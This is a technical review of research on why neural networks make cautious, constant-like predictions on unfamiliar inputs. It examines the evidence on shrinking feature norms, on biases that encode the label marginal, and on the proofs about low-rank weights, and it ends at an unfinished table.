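In the first layer of the two-dimensional example, the share of the feature's squared norm that lies along the directions the weights amplify most is 1 for the familiar input and 0.36 for the unfamiliar one. In both networks, this share fell as the shift increased.

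The mechanism requires both the signal and the share to fall, since either can fall without the other. A shorter feature can weaken the signal without changing the share, which depends only on direction because it divides by the feature's own squared norm. The share can also fall while the signal stays the same. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* considers an unfamiliar input whose feature equals a familiar one plus an anomaly in the suppressed directions. For instance, adding (0, 1) to the familiar feature (1, 0) cuts the share to a half, but the matrix diag(1, 0) still returns (1, 0). Kang and colleagues found that both the share and the signal fell.

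The third measurement concerns the model constants. Kang and colleagues recorded the zero-signal output g(a(b)) at one of the final layers of a cross-entropy model and one of the reward models, and it closely matched the OCS in both. The next section covers how training brings the biases to these values.

The zero-signal output is the prediction that would result if the signal vanished, but no test input has a signal of exactly zero. How close a real input's prediction comes to this output depends on the size of its signal relative to the biases, whereas the first measurement compares its signal with that of training inputs. A ratio of 0.25 in that measurement means that the signal is half its usual length. At half size, the toy head from the first section still favours the class that the input supported. At a tenth of full size, a ratio of 0.01, its prediction is close to the OCS.

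Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis on their ImageNet network, a ResNet50, with ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R as the unfamiliar inputs. They report that the trends from the smaller networks seem to hold for this network too. This is the strongest of these results because the network is much larger and the shifts are natural.

ResNets, however, have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Some of the signal that a weight matrix fails to pass on can therefore bypass it. The formula f(x) = g(a(Wφ(x) + b)) leaves out this route, so setting Wφ(x) to zero removes all information about the input only at a layer that no skip connection bypasses.

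### Networks with and without normalization

Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which could undo any shrinking. To check this, Kang and colleagues used AlexNet, an older convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and the four-layer network for MNIST. They trained each with no normalization, with batch normalization and with layer normalization, and kept everything else the same. All the versions showed similar trends to the original analysis.

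During training, batch normalization standardizes each feature entry with the mean and variance of the current batch. At test time, it normally uses fixed averages of these statistics from training. It then scales and shifts every input's features by the same constants, so it cannot selectively enlarge the features of an unfamiliar input. These averages become part of the model constants.

Layer normalization standardizes the entries of each input's feature vector, so familiar and unfamiliar features have the same length afterward. A loss of length in one layer therefore can't carry over to the next. Any later shrinking must come from the feature's direction relative to the weights that follow.

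In the two-dimensional example, resetting each feature to length 1 before every layer imitates layer normalization. The unfamiliar signal then has norm 0.72 after the first layer, 0.88 after the second and 0.96 after the third, so its difference from the familiar signal almost disappears. The real networks with layer normalization still showed the decline in feature norm. Their later layers must therefore have responded to directions in which unfamiliar features were newly weak. A chain of identical linear layers, like the one in the example, cannot reproduce this.

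These runs cover two small networks, two datasets and synthetic shifts. The comparison shows that the trend persists with normalization, but not whether normalization weakens it.

### Evidence that the overlap causes the shrinking

These measurements are all correlational. As the shift grows, the overlap falls, the signal weakens and the predictions approach the OCS, but no experiment in the paper changes the overlap and then measures the norm.

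The formula for ‖Wφ‖² implies that moving a feature of fixed length from the top singular directions to ones with smaller singular values must weaken the signal at that layer. It is still unclear how much of the decline in later layers this accounts for. Kang and colleagues plotted the signal at many layers but the overlap with the top singular directions at only one layer of each network, so the plots don't show whether the signal drops most at the layers where the overlap is lowest.

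Rotating a digit barely changes its total brightness or contrast, and adding noise to a photograph usually increases the variance of its pixels. The signal in the later layers still fell in both cases, so the network itself must reduce it. Blurred photographs do have less contrast than sharp ones, which could contribute to the results on blurred faces.

The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report also fit a link between feature norms and predictions. Predictions moved away from the OCS for adversarially altered digits and for faces with impulse noise, and both produced larger features than the originals. Kang and colleagues suggest that the adversarial alteration aligns the digits' features more closely with the weights, but this is a conjecture because they don't report the overlap between features and weights for these inputs.

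One could test this mechanism directly by rotating part of a familiar input's feature at some layer out of the top singular directions, keeping its length fixed, and passing the result through the rest of the network. If the mechanism is right, the signal in later layers should weaken by about as much as it does for unfamiliar inputs with the same overlap with those directions, and the prediction should move toward the OCS. Rotating an unfamiliar input's feature back into the top directions should have the opposite effect.

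The closest existing intervention concerns the null space, the set of directions that a weight matrix maps to zero. *Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) summarizes a study that identified features in the null space as one way networks fail on unfamiliar inputs. The study used orthogonal gradient descent to reduce this null-space occupancy, and the networks generalized better. This supports the idea that poor overlap between features and weights harms performance. However, the intervention changes the weights during training, and the study measured generalization rather than the norm of the signal, so it tests a related claim.

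### Overlap in detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Research on OOD detection has arrived at almost the same measurement from a different direction. *NECO* (2023) proposes a detector that takes the main directions of variation of the training features, P, and scores an input with feature h by

‖Pᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

This differs in two ways from the share that Kang and colleagues calculate. It is not squared, so the unfamiliar input in the two-dimensional example would score 0.6 instead of 0.36. Its directions also come from the training features, while Kang and colleagues take theirs from the weights. The two sets of directions coincide only if the weights and training features overlap as they should under the mechanism.

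*NECO* reports that familiar and unfamiliar features become orthogonal during training, in both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-B) trained on CIFAR-10. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that unfamiliar features therefore lie near the origin when projected onto the subspace of the training features. *NECO* also adjusts its score for the vision transformer, because that model's penultimate layer does not behave straightforwardly as a feature. The adjustment adds information about the predicted classes, so good detection with the adjusted score isn't evidence about feature overlap alone.

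Zöngür and colleagues instead split the last hidden layer using the singular value decomposition of the head's weights, which is closer to what Kang and colleagues did. One part contains the directions that contribute most to the output, and the other contains those that contribute least. Under large shifts, the second part separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the whole feature did. They think this is because the classification objective leaves these directions largely unaffected, which agrees with the argument about gradients above.

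Under small shifts, by contrast, some detection methods worked better when they used only the directions that matter most to the output, because the others interfered. An unfamiliar input that resembles the training data may therefore differ from it mainly in the directions the weights respond to. Under this mechanism, the features of such inputs should shrink little, and it gives no reason to expect cautious predictions for them.

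### Feature norms as a sign of learned content in text

If features are long when an input matches what the network learned, their norm should indicate which words in a text the network can use. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this in rationalization, the task of selecting the few words in a text that justify its label. A standard rationalization system has two networks, an extractor that selects words and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone.

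They first trained such a system to predict the sentiment about aroma in beer reviews. In the test reviews, people had marked the words that justify the label. The researchers replaced some of these words with random words from the rest of the same review and recorded the norm of the encoder's final representation, which is the input to the predictor's last linear layer. The norm grew as the proportion of genuine words increased. Once about 60 per cent of the words were genuine, accuracy and loss improved only slowly, but the norm rose faster than before. Reviews of beer appearance and of hotels showed a similar trend.

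This is a useful graded test because all the words come from the same review and only their relevance changes. But random replacement also breaks up sentences, so the norm may partly reflect how fluent the text is. The experiment extends the finding about norms from images to text, but it doesn't measure overlap with the weights, so the explanation remains an assumption borrowed from Kang and colleagues.

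Liu, Deng and colleagues then trained the extractor to select words that maximize the norm instead of words that make the prediction accurate. They still trained the predictor on the classification loss. They scored the selections with F1, which combines precision (the share of selected words that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the system selected).

| Task | Predictor's encoder | F1, standard objective | F1, norm objective |
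|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | Recurrent network | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Beer aroma | Recurrent network | 65.8 | 68.7 |
| Hotel service | Recurrent network | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Hotel cleanliness | Recurrent network | 35.6 | 39.8 |
| Beer appearance | BERT | 25.2 | 49.9 |
| Beer aroma | BERT | 32.0 | 57.6 |
| Bird photographs | ResNet18 | 35.0 | 49.1 |

BERT is a transformer, and the last row applies the method to the pixels of images. The norm objective did better in every row, though not always by a clear margin. With the recurrent network, the standard objective's score on beer aroma varied by about 10 points between runs, which is more than the norm objective's gain. The baseline results for BERT come from another paper, so the comparison in those rows is less direct.

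There is also some circularity, because the predictor trains on the words that the extractor selects. The predictor learns from the words that the extractor happens to favour early, and their norm then increases. The agreement with the words that people marked suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

Liu, Deng and colleagues also argue that an input without learned information should give a small norm because it acts like random noise. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal, so by their argument the input's dot product with every column of the weight matrix is close to zero, and so is the norm of the result.

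The argument is incomplete, because many tiny dot products can add up. A matrix with as many orthonormal columns as the input has dimensions preserves the length of every input, including pure noise. A random input shrinks because the weights have low rank. If they respond equally to r directions out of p and to no others, a random input keeps on average a fraction r/p of its squared norm. With 10 directions out of 100, it keeps about a third of its length. That reduction is large, but the result is far from zero, and the features of real unfamiliar inputs are not random. Liu, Deng and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues for the claim that the norm approaches zero, but Kang and colleagues measured a decline relative to training inputs.

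### Transformers

The experiments with BERT and ViT-B show that norms or directions contain some of the expected information in transformers. Kang and colleagues also found drift in a transformer, the DistilBERT model for Amazon reviews, but they analyzed only image networks layer by layer.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in two families of large language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama, whose last hidden state became sparser as tasks became harder. Its main measure is the share of the squared norm in the vector's largest entries, for example the largest 10 per cent, and a larger share means a sparser vector. On 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, this share rose with each level. It also rose when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, and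 when the context was longer. In the experiments with longer contexts, the change emerged almost entirely in the final layers, much as the signal shrank most in the later layers of the image networks.

However, this measure doesn't test the mechanism. It doesn't measure the norm, since doubling a vector leaves the share unchanged. It also doesn't use the weights, so a concentrated feature could lie inside or outside their row space.

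The result that familiar features are spread over more entries is compatible with the mechanism, in which they occupy few directions. For example, the multiples of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) are spread evenly over four entries but form a single direction. Difficulty is also not the same as unfamiliarity, so Jin and colleagues separated the two by training transformers from scratch on synthetic facts. In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, the largest 10 per cent of entries held 45.7 per cent of the squared norm for memorized facts and 46.2 per cent for facts that required unfamiliar combinations of rules. The difference is small, and the smaller models showed no clear trend.

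Raw norms are also hard to compare between language models. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) finds extremely large differences in average hidden-state norm between architectures, which it attributes to the number of dimensions, the type of normalization and internal scaling. A large norm doesn't imply an uncertain output either. Any test of the mechanism therefore has to compare each model's norms with its own norms on familiar inputs, as Kang and colleagues did with their ratio.

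The mechanism also applies less well to some language models because of their architecture. Llama models normalize the last hidden state just before the head, so the feature that reaches the head has a nearly fixed length. Their linear layers also have no bias vectors. An unfamiliar feature could still point away from the directions the head responds to, but no biases would then determine the output. If the signal were zero, the head would give every word in the vocabulary the same probability, which is far from the word frequencies in the training text.

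## Why do a network's biases encode the best constant?

Claim B is that a network's biases alone produce an output close to the OCS. Shrinking features give no reason to expect this. Kang and colleagues found a close match in two trained networks, a reward model and a classifier with balanced classes. The reward model is the better evidence, because biases of zero would also have matched the classifier's OCS.

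### What training requires of the last bias

For a linear head trained with squared error, a short calculation gives the exact condition. Once training has converged, a small change in b no longer changes the average loss, so the derivative with respect to b is zero:

(2/N) Σᵢ (Wφ(xᵢ) + b − yᵢ) = 0, and therefore b = ȳ − Wφ̄

Here φ̄ is the mean feature of the training inputs and ȳ is the mean label. The head therefore outputs ȳ when the feature equals φ̄. When the feature is zero, it outputs b, which equals ȳ only if Wφ̄ = 0.

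Suppose there are two training examples, with features 1 and 3 and labels 2.5 and 5.5. Then φ̄ = 2 and ȳ = 4, the best weight is w = 1.5, and the bias is b = 4 − 1.5 × 2 = 1. If an input's feature is 0, the prediction is 1, which is below both training labels and far from the OCS of 4.

Two networks can have different biases and still make the same prediction on every input. If the earlier layers subtract 2 from every feature, the training features become −1 and 1, the weight stays at 1.5 and the bias becomes 4. The predictions don't change, but a zero feature now gives 4 instead of 1. Both networks have the same training loss, so claim B depends on something else, such as the architecture or the path that training takes.

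Neural collapse, in which the rows of W align with the centred class means, is one way for Wφ̄ to vanish. If the classes are equally common and every class mean has the same dot product with the overall mean φ̄, each row of W is then orthogonal to φ̄. Real features may satisfy this symmetry between classes only roughly.

### The weaker condition under cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the bias of class k is qₖ(x) − 1 if the example belongs to class k, and qₖ(x) if it doesn't. Setting the average to zero gives

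(1/N) Σᵢ qₖ(xᵢ) = pₖ

The average prediction on the training data therefore matches the label marginal. This holds for any network whose output bias is trained without weight decay, however complicated the earlier layers are. Claim B also requires softmax(b) itself to match the label marginal.

A head's average prediction can match the label marginal even when its bias does not encode the best constant. In one two-class example, half of the training examples have feature 1, and 20 per cent of these belong to class A. The other half have feature 3, and 80 per cent of these belong to class A. Each class therefore makes up 50 per cent of the labels. The best head gives log-odds for class A of −1.39 at feature 1 and 1.39 at feature 3, which requires a weight of 1.39 and a bias of −2.77. Its average prediction is 50 per cent, as the condition requires. But at a feature of zero it gives class A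 a probability of 1/17, or about 6 per cent, so a vanishing feature would produce a confident prediction of class B instead of the best constant prediction of 50 per cent.

### Networks learn the constant first

The biases may end up near the OCS because of the order in which networks learn. In the preprint *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) show that networks tend to learn the OCS before they learn to distinguish between inputs.

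The theory concerns two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by two weight matrices and have no activation function. The training task has eight inputs, each with several labels arranged in a hierarchy, so that some labels apply to many inputs and others to few. The loss is squared error, so the OCS is the average label vector.

The singular value decomposition of the correlation matrix between inputs and labels splits this task into modes. Each mode pairs a direction among the inputs with a direction among the labels. Starting from small weights, the network learns each mode along an S-shaped curve, which reaches half its final height at time

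t = (τ/2s) ln(s/(d·a₀) − 1)

In this formula, s is the mode's singular value, d is the strength of the corresponding direction in the inputs, a₀ is the mode's initial strength in the network, and τ depends on the learning rate. With d = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 1 takes 3.45τ and a mode with s = 2 takes 1.90τ. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that researchers first derived this order of learning in 2014, and that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

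A bias changes this order because it acts as an extra input feature that always equals 1. The first layer's output W¹x + b equals a single matrix, with b as its first column, applied to the vector (1, x). All the training inputs then share this feature, which strengthens the constant mode, the one that gives every input the same output.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for eight one-hot inputs, each with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The matrix of dot products between these inputs is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1. The extra feature adds 1 to every entry, which raises the eigenvalue of the constant vector to 1 + 8 = 9. The other eigenvalues stay at 1 because their eigenvectors have entries that sum to zero. The singular value s is proportional to the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue, so it triples for the constant mode. The network then learns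 the OCS about three times as fast as it would without the bias, even if the bias starts at zero.

Rubruck and colleagues prove that the constant mode has the largest singular value under two conditions. First, every input has the same dot product with the mean input, and every label vector has the same dot product with the mean label vector. Second, all dot products between inputs, and between label vectors, are positive. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, the top eigenvector then has entries of a single sign. The constant vector is the only such eigenvector, because the others are orthogonal to it and must have entries of both signs.

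A last-layer bias has an even faster effect because it changes the prediction directly, while a first-layer bias reaches the output only through the second-layer weights, which are small at the start of training.

### Convolutional networks and shared features of images

Rubruck and colleagues then replaced the eight inputs with images from eight MNIST classes and trained convolutional networks on the same labels. Early in training, these networks gave nearly the same output for every image, and that output approached the OCS. They learned to distinguish the classes only later. The appendix reports similar experiments with CIFAR-10, photographs of celebrities' faces, other losses, and tasks without a hierarchy.

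Without biases, linear networks did not go through this phase on the one-hot inputs, but convolutional networks did on MNIST, probably because the images have a common component. Handwritten digits mostly occupy the middle of the image, so any two overlap, and the overlap serves the same purpose as a constant feature.

To test this, Rubruck and colleagues built an "orthogonal" version of MNIST by copying each class into its own subspace of a larger image, which removed all correlation between classes. On this dataset, convolutional networks without biases no longer moved toward the OCS early in training. The matrix of dot products between images also supports the explanation. For standard MNIST, the matrix had one dominant eigenvector, which was nearly constant across images. The orthogonal version had no such eigenvector, while CIFAR-10 and the celebrity photographs resembled standard MNIST.

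This control is convincing because the networks had no biases in either condition and only the correlation between classes changed. It shows that networks can learn the OCS early in two ways, through biases or through weights that respond to what the inputs have in common. The study also trained ten people on the hierarchical task over three days and found that they too overused common labels early on, but it couldn't determine which mechanism, if either, was responsible.

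### Does the constant stay in the biases?

The second route is a problem for claim B. A ReLU network without biases outputs zero when its signal is zero, whatever it learned early in training. Its constant prediction depends on a component that the training inputs share, so it won't make that prediction on an unfamiliar input that lacks this component. Claim B therefore depends on where the network stores the OCS at the end of training, as well as on the network learning it early.

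The equations of Rubruck and colleagues describe how an output bias b changes during training. At every moment, b moves toward ȳ − Wφ̄. In a deep linear network that starts with small weights, Wφ̄ is near zero at first, so b moves toward the mean label ȳ. As the weights grow, Wφ̄ may grow too, and b then moves away from ȳ. In the earlier example with two training examples, b would first move toward 4 and later fall to 1. The average prediction would stay near 4 during that fall, as the constant moved from the bias into the weights.

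Their solution for a first-layer bias also determines the final split. If every input has the same dot product with the mean input x̄ and the weights start close to zero, the trained network's output for an input of zero is

ȳ / (1 + ‖x̄‖²)

The constant feature and the mean input contribute to the OCS in proportion to their squared lengths, which are 1 and ‖x̄‖². For eight one-hot inputs, ‖x̄‖² is 1/8, so the bias supplies eight ninths of the OCS and claim B nearly holds. If the mean input has norm 3, the bias supplies only a tenth.

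By this formula, if the inputs are centred to have zero mean, the bias contains the entire OCS. Kang and colleagues normalized the pixels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 before training, which usually subtracts the average brightness. This may have helped their networks store the OCS in the biases, although the formula applies to linear networks and theirs were nonlinear. One could test this by training the same network on centred and uncentred images and comparing the zero-signal outputs.

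### A theorem about the final bias

Kang and colleagues give their own theoretical argument for claim B in Proposition 4.2. It applies to classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The network's ReLU layers have no biases and produce a single number f(x), to which one bias b is added. The exponential loss on an example is e^(−y(f(x) + b)). Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

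Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making its outputs larger. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction converges. The examples with the smallest margin y·f(x), called margin points, contribute almost all of the remaining loss. The final bias is proportional to the sum of their labels (Proposition 4.2). Kang and colleagues conclude that the bias will approximate the OCS if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the training data.

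We can compare this with the actual OCS. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, a constant output f has a total loss of N₊e^(−f) + N₋e^f. Its derivative is zero when

f\* = ½ ln(N₊/N₋)

If 80 per cent of the examples are positive, f\* = ½ ln 4 = 0.69. But b is a single number, so "proportional to" determines only its sign. A bias of 0.07 or 70 would satisfy the proposition as well as 0.69 does. If the margin points have equally many positive and negative labels, the labels sum to zero and the proposition doesn't determine the sign either.

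The size of the bias matters because the OCS is a hedged prediction. Under the exponential loss, an output f corresponds to log-odds of 2f, so an output of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of 80 per cent for the positive class. In the proof, the bias grows without limit, which would mean near certainty about one class.

The proof also gives all margin points equal weight, claiming that they all have the same loss. This step is doubtful because the proposition defines the margin without the bias, but the loss includes it. Two examples with opposite labels and the same margin m have losses e^(−m−b) and e^(−m+b), which are equal only if b is zero. Adding the bias to the definition doesn't fully fix this. As the weights grow, a fixed difference between two margins becomes negligible relative to them, but it still changes the ratio of the losses.

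A one-weight network, f(x) = wx, makes the problem concrete. Suppose that there are two positive examples at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1. All three have the margin w, so all are margin points, and their labels sum to +1. By the proposition, the bias should keep growing in the positive direction. Gradient flow actually changes it at the rate

e^(−w) (2e^(−b) − e^b)

This is zero when e^(2b) = 2, so the bias settles at ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 while w continues to grow. The negative example then has twice the loss of each positive one, so the two classes' gradients with respect to the bias cancel. This value is exactly the OCS for two positive examples and one negative. In this case, the bias encodes the OCS more precisely than the proposition implies, because the margin points have unequal weights.

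The result depends on the inputs being symmetric around zero. If there is one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = 0, the classes are balanced and the OCS is zero, but the bias must be negative to classify x = 0 correctly. Gradient flow drives it toward minus infinity, half as fast as w grows. The only margin point under the proposition's definition is the negative example, so the margin points don't have the same mix of labels as the training data and the conclusion about the OCS doesn't apply. The proof gives no reason to think that margin points usually have the same mix as the training data, and a network's hardest examples could easily contain too many from one class.

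### Where language models store word frequencies

Language models are a better test of claim B than image classifiers trained on balanced classes, because some words are far more common than others. The OCS of a model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) is the unigram distribution, the frequency of each token in the training text.

Language models also learn the best constant, the unigram distribution, early in training. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to translate between English and three other languages. After a few hundred updates, the models' predictions closely matched the unigram distribution, regardless of the preceding text.

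However, when the output bias started at zero, it barely changed during training and did not come to encode the constant. The trained models still gave higher probabilities to frequent tokens when Meister and colleagues removed the bias, so other parameters must have encoded the frequencies. When they instead started the bias at the logarithm of the token frequencies, it again barely changed, but removing it made the models give lower probabilities to frequent tokens. Models initialized this way performed as well as or better than the standard ones on five of six datasets. Two models can therefore perform similarly while storing the constant in different parameters.

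A plausible reason the bias barely moves is that the optimizer, Adam, changes each parameter by a similar small amount at every step. Changing a bias entry shifts a token's logit only by that amount, whereas the changes in many weights add up.

The output bias is one of several constants in a transformer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, examined the others near the output in trained BERT and GPT-2 models. GPT-2 has no output bias, but the layer normalization just before its logits adds a learned bias vector. The researchers removed this vector and measured how far the average prediction diverged from the word frequencies in the training text. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting human-written text.

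| GPT-2 model | Divergence, bias present | Divergence, bias removed | Perplexity, bias present | Perplexity, bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The bias vector accounts for much of the small model's match to word frequencies, but removing it has little effect in the two largest models. In both sizes of BERT, removing the same vector raised the divergence from about 0.2 to 0.39, while removing either of the other two biases in the head, including the output bias, raised it by only 0.02 or 0.03.

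Other measurements support a link between this vector and the OCS. In GPT-2 small, the dot product of the bias vector with each word's output weights had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. When Kobayashi and colleagues continued training the model on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation with word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, and the correlation with word frequencies in the original text fell slightly, to 0.73. The bias therefore partly followed the label marginal of the new training data, as expected from claim B.

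These results still do not establish claim B. The divergence measures how closely the average prediction on ordinary text matches the word frequencies, a weaker condition that cross-entropy training already tends to satisfy. A rank correlation shows that the bias favours common words, but not that it would give each of them the right probability if the rest of the signal vanished. As in Llama models, the normalization also keeps the input-dependent part of the feature from shrinking to zero, so the bias can't come to dominate.

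Transformers can also approach token frequencies through parts that depend on the input. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that a model's less confident predictions tend to be closer to the token frequency distribution. The paper identified individual "token frequency neurons" that contribute to this. They change the output along the direction of that distribution, moving the prediction closer to it or further away.

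A neuron's activation varies with the input, so these neurons are not model constants. They could bring a prediction to the OCS through a strong signal rather than a weak one, and setting the signal to zero would remove their effect along with everything else the signal carries. A language model's predictions could therefore drift toward the OCS (claim C) without claim A or claim B being true. But the correlation concerns the model's confidence, and a model can be unsure about a familiar sentence that has many possible continuations.

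## What has been proved about small features on unfamiliar inputs?

Kang and colleagues support their measurements with two results about a simplified network. Proposition 4.1 gives a lower bound on the size of features on familiar inputs. Theorem 4.1 gives an upper bound on the size of the output for unfamiliar inputs whose features point in the wrong directions. Together they would show that the weak signal on unfamiliar inputs follows from how such networks train if the upper bound were below the lower bound, but as printed it isn't. The proof also needs two assumptions that are hard to justify.

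### The simplified network

The network is the one from Proposition 4.2, on the final bias, but without that bias. It has L layers of weights:

f(W; x) = W_L a(W_{L−1} … a(W₁x))

Here a is the ReLU function and W is the set of all weights. The sign of the output gives the predicted class, and training again uses gradient flow on the exponential loss. Since this network has no constant part, Proposition 4.1 and Theorem 4.1 concern only the size of the signal.

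The theory covers only inputs with norm at most 1, so it leaves out inputs that are unfamiliar because they are large. This matters because a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles.

The network is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α, here α^L. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network makes every output eight times as large without changing any predicted class. It also enlarges the margins y·f(W; x) of correctly classified examples, so margins are meaningful only relative to the size of the weights.

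The proofs use two norms of the weight matrices. The operator norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The stable rank, a continuous stand-in for the rank, is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the operator norm. It is 1 for diag(1, 0), 1.25 for diag(1, 0.5) and 2 for diag(1, 1), and it equals 1 only for matrices of rank one.

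### Where gradient flow ends up

The weights grow forever once the network classifies every training example correctly. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li identified the direction of this growth in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). They assumed that the direction settles, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved it in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020). The limit is a stationary point of this problem:

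minimise ½‖W‖² subject to yᵢ f(W; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

The solution is the network with the smallest weight norm that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A stationary point, or KKT point, satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, meaning that, to first order, no small change in the weights reduces their norm while keeping every margin at least 1.

Minimising the norm balances the weights across layers. For example, if a network is a chain of two positive weights and its output for x = 1, w₁w₂, must be at least 1, the weights (1, 1) have a squared norm of 2, while (4, ¼) give the same output with a squared norm of about 16. In general, all the layers of a minimum-norm network have the same Frobenius norm.

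### Why deep networks with small weights have low rank

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, showed that a deep enough network that solves this problem exactly must have weight matrices of low stable rank. Their proof compares the best deep network with one built by hand.

Suppose a network with k layers, each with a Frobenius norm of at most B, gives every example a margin of 1. To build a network with k′ layers, scale down the k original layers and add layers that only pass the result along. ReLU blocks negative numbers, so passing along a number that may have either sign takes two neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. Each added layer is then a multiple of the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The minimum-norm network is no larger than this one, so the Frobenius norm of each of its layers is at most

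√2 · (B/√2)^(k/k′) · √((k′+1)/k′)

The operator norms can't be small, however. An input of norm at most 1 produces an output of size at least 1, so the operator norms must multiply to at least 1, and their average is at least 1 too. Dividing one bound by the other gives

average of (operator norm / Frobenius norm) ≥ (1/√2) · (√2/B)^(k/k′) · √(k′/(k′+1))

As the depth k′ grows, the right side tends to 1/√2 (about 0.71). A layer with this ratio has a stable rank of 2. If the task is instead to fit non-negative numbers, a single neuron can pass along the result, and Timor and colleagues get a ratio that tends to 1, where a ratio of 1 means the layer has rank one.

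The identity matrix and the rank-one matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can both carry a signed number whose positive and negative parts are stored in two ReLU neurons. For c ≥ 0, the rank-one matrix sends (c, 0) to (c, −c), which ReLU turns back into (c, 0), and it preserves (0, c) in the same way. The identity has stable rank 2 but smaller weights, with a Frobenius norm of 1.41 compared with 2 for the rank-one matrix.

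### The floor for familiar inputs

Proposition 4.1 assumes that the trained network gives every training example a margin of at least γ and that the operator norm of each layer is at most C₀^(1/L), so that all L layers together stretch a vector by at most C₀. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of N training examples, the features f_j(x) at every layer j then satisfy

average ‖f_j(x)‖ ≥ (1/C₀)(γ − error)

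The average is over the training distribution, and the error is of order √(log(1/δ)/N) + C₁ log m/(Nγ), where m is the network's width.

The proof works backward from the output. ReLU never lengthens a vector, and the layers after layer j stretch it by at most C₀, so an output of size γ requires a feature of size at least γ/C₀. A generalization bound then extends this from the training examples to new inputs from the same distribution, most of which also get a large margin. (The appendix prints this bound with its inequality reversed, although a later line uses the right direction.)

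The constant C₁ must be at least C₀^(3L/2), which grows exponentially with depth unless C₀ is 1. For C₀ = 2, ten layers and a width of 100, C₁ is at least 32,768. The error term then falls below a margin of 1 only with more than about 150,000 training examples, even if we ignore the constants that the notation hides. With twenty layers, the required number is about five billion. The appendix states different conditions on C₀ and C₁, but its proof uses the ones in the main text. Depth makes the weights low-rank, so the lower bound disappears in the same limit in which the other half of the theory becomes strongest.

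### The ceiling for unfamiliar inputs

Theorem 4.1 starts from a shallower and narrower network that fits the training data with a margin of 1. It then considers the solution that gradient flow reaches in a deeper and wider network. For each layer j of this solution there is a single direction, with a projection matrix A_j onto it. If, at any layer, the unfamiliar features have an average component of at most ε along this direction, then

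average |f(W; x)| ≲ C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L))

C₂ is a constant that depends on the shallower network.

The proof first adapts the result of Timor and colleagues to argue that every weight matrix is almost rank one. It then splits the feature at layer j into a component along the matrix's main direction, which is at most ε by assumption, and a leftover in all other directions. Only the smaller singular values can produce the leftover, so it is small if the matrix is almost rank one. Finally, the remaining layers stretch the feature by at most C₀.

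### Does the ceiling fall below the floor?

If the unfamiliar features have no component along the special directions, only the term after ε remains in the upper bound. The theorem would show that the output collapses in deep networks only if this term tended to 0 as L grows. But C₂^(−1/L) and √((L+1)/L) both tend to 1, so the bound tends to C₀(ε + 1).

This bound is no better than what we know without the theorem. The input has norm at most 1, and the layers together stretch it by at most C₀, so the output for any input, familiar or not, has norm at most C₀. The familiar outputs have an average norm of at least about 1, and C₀ can't be less than 1 if the network reaches a margin of 1. The upper bound on unfamiliar outputs therefore stays above the lower bound on familiar ones, even at ε = 0. The remainder can be slightly below 1 at a finite depth if C₂ is large enough, but it then rises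 toward 1 as the network gets deeper, the opposite of the intended effect.

In their appendix, Kang and colleagues first show that the leftover part of a weight matrix, relative to its operator norm, is at most √(stable rank − 1). The next inequality in the proof drops the "− 1", which loosens the bound. With the tighter bound, the theorem would show a collapse if the stable rank tended to 1, because the bound would then tend to 0.

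But their argument doesn't show that the stable rank tends to 1. Their inequality for the ratio of operator norm to Frobenius norm has the same factor of 1/√2 as that of Timor and colleagues. They then combine this factor with other constants into C′ and write the bound using the L-th root of C′. Taking the L-th root makes the factor tend to 1 as L grows, but in the original inequality it is about 0.71 at every depth. This objection comes from comparing the two printed proofs, not from a published correction.

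The table shows the remainder for an example in which the shallower network has three layers with Frobenius norms of at most 3.

| Depth L | Remainder as printed | "Minus one" kept | "Minus one" kept and √2 outside the root | Bound on stable rank, √2 outside the root |
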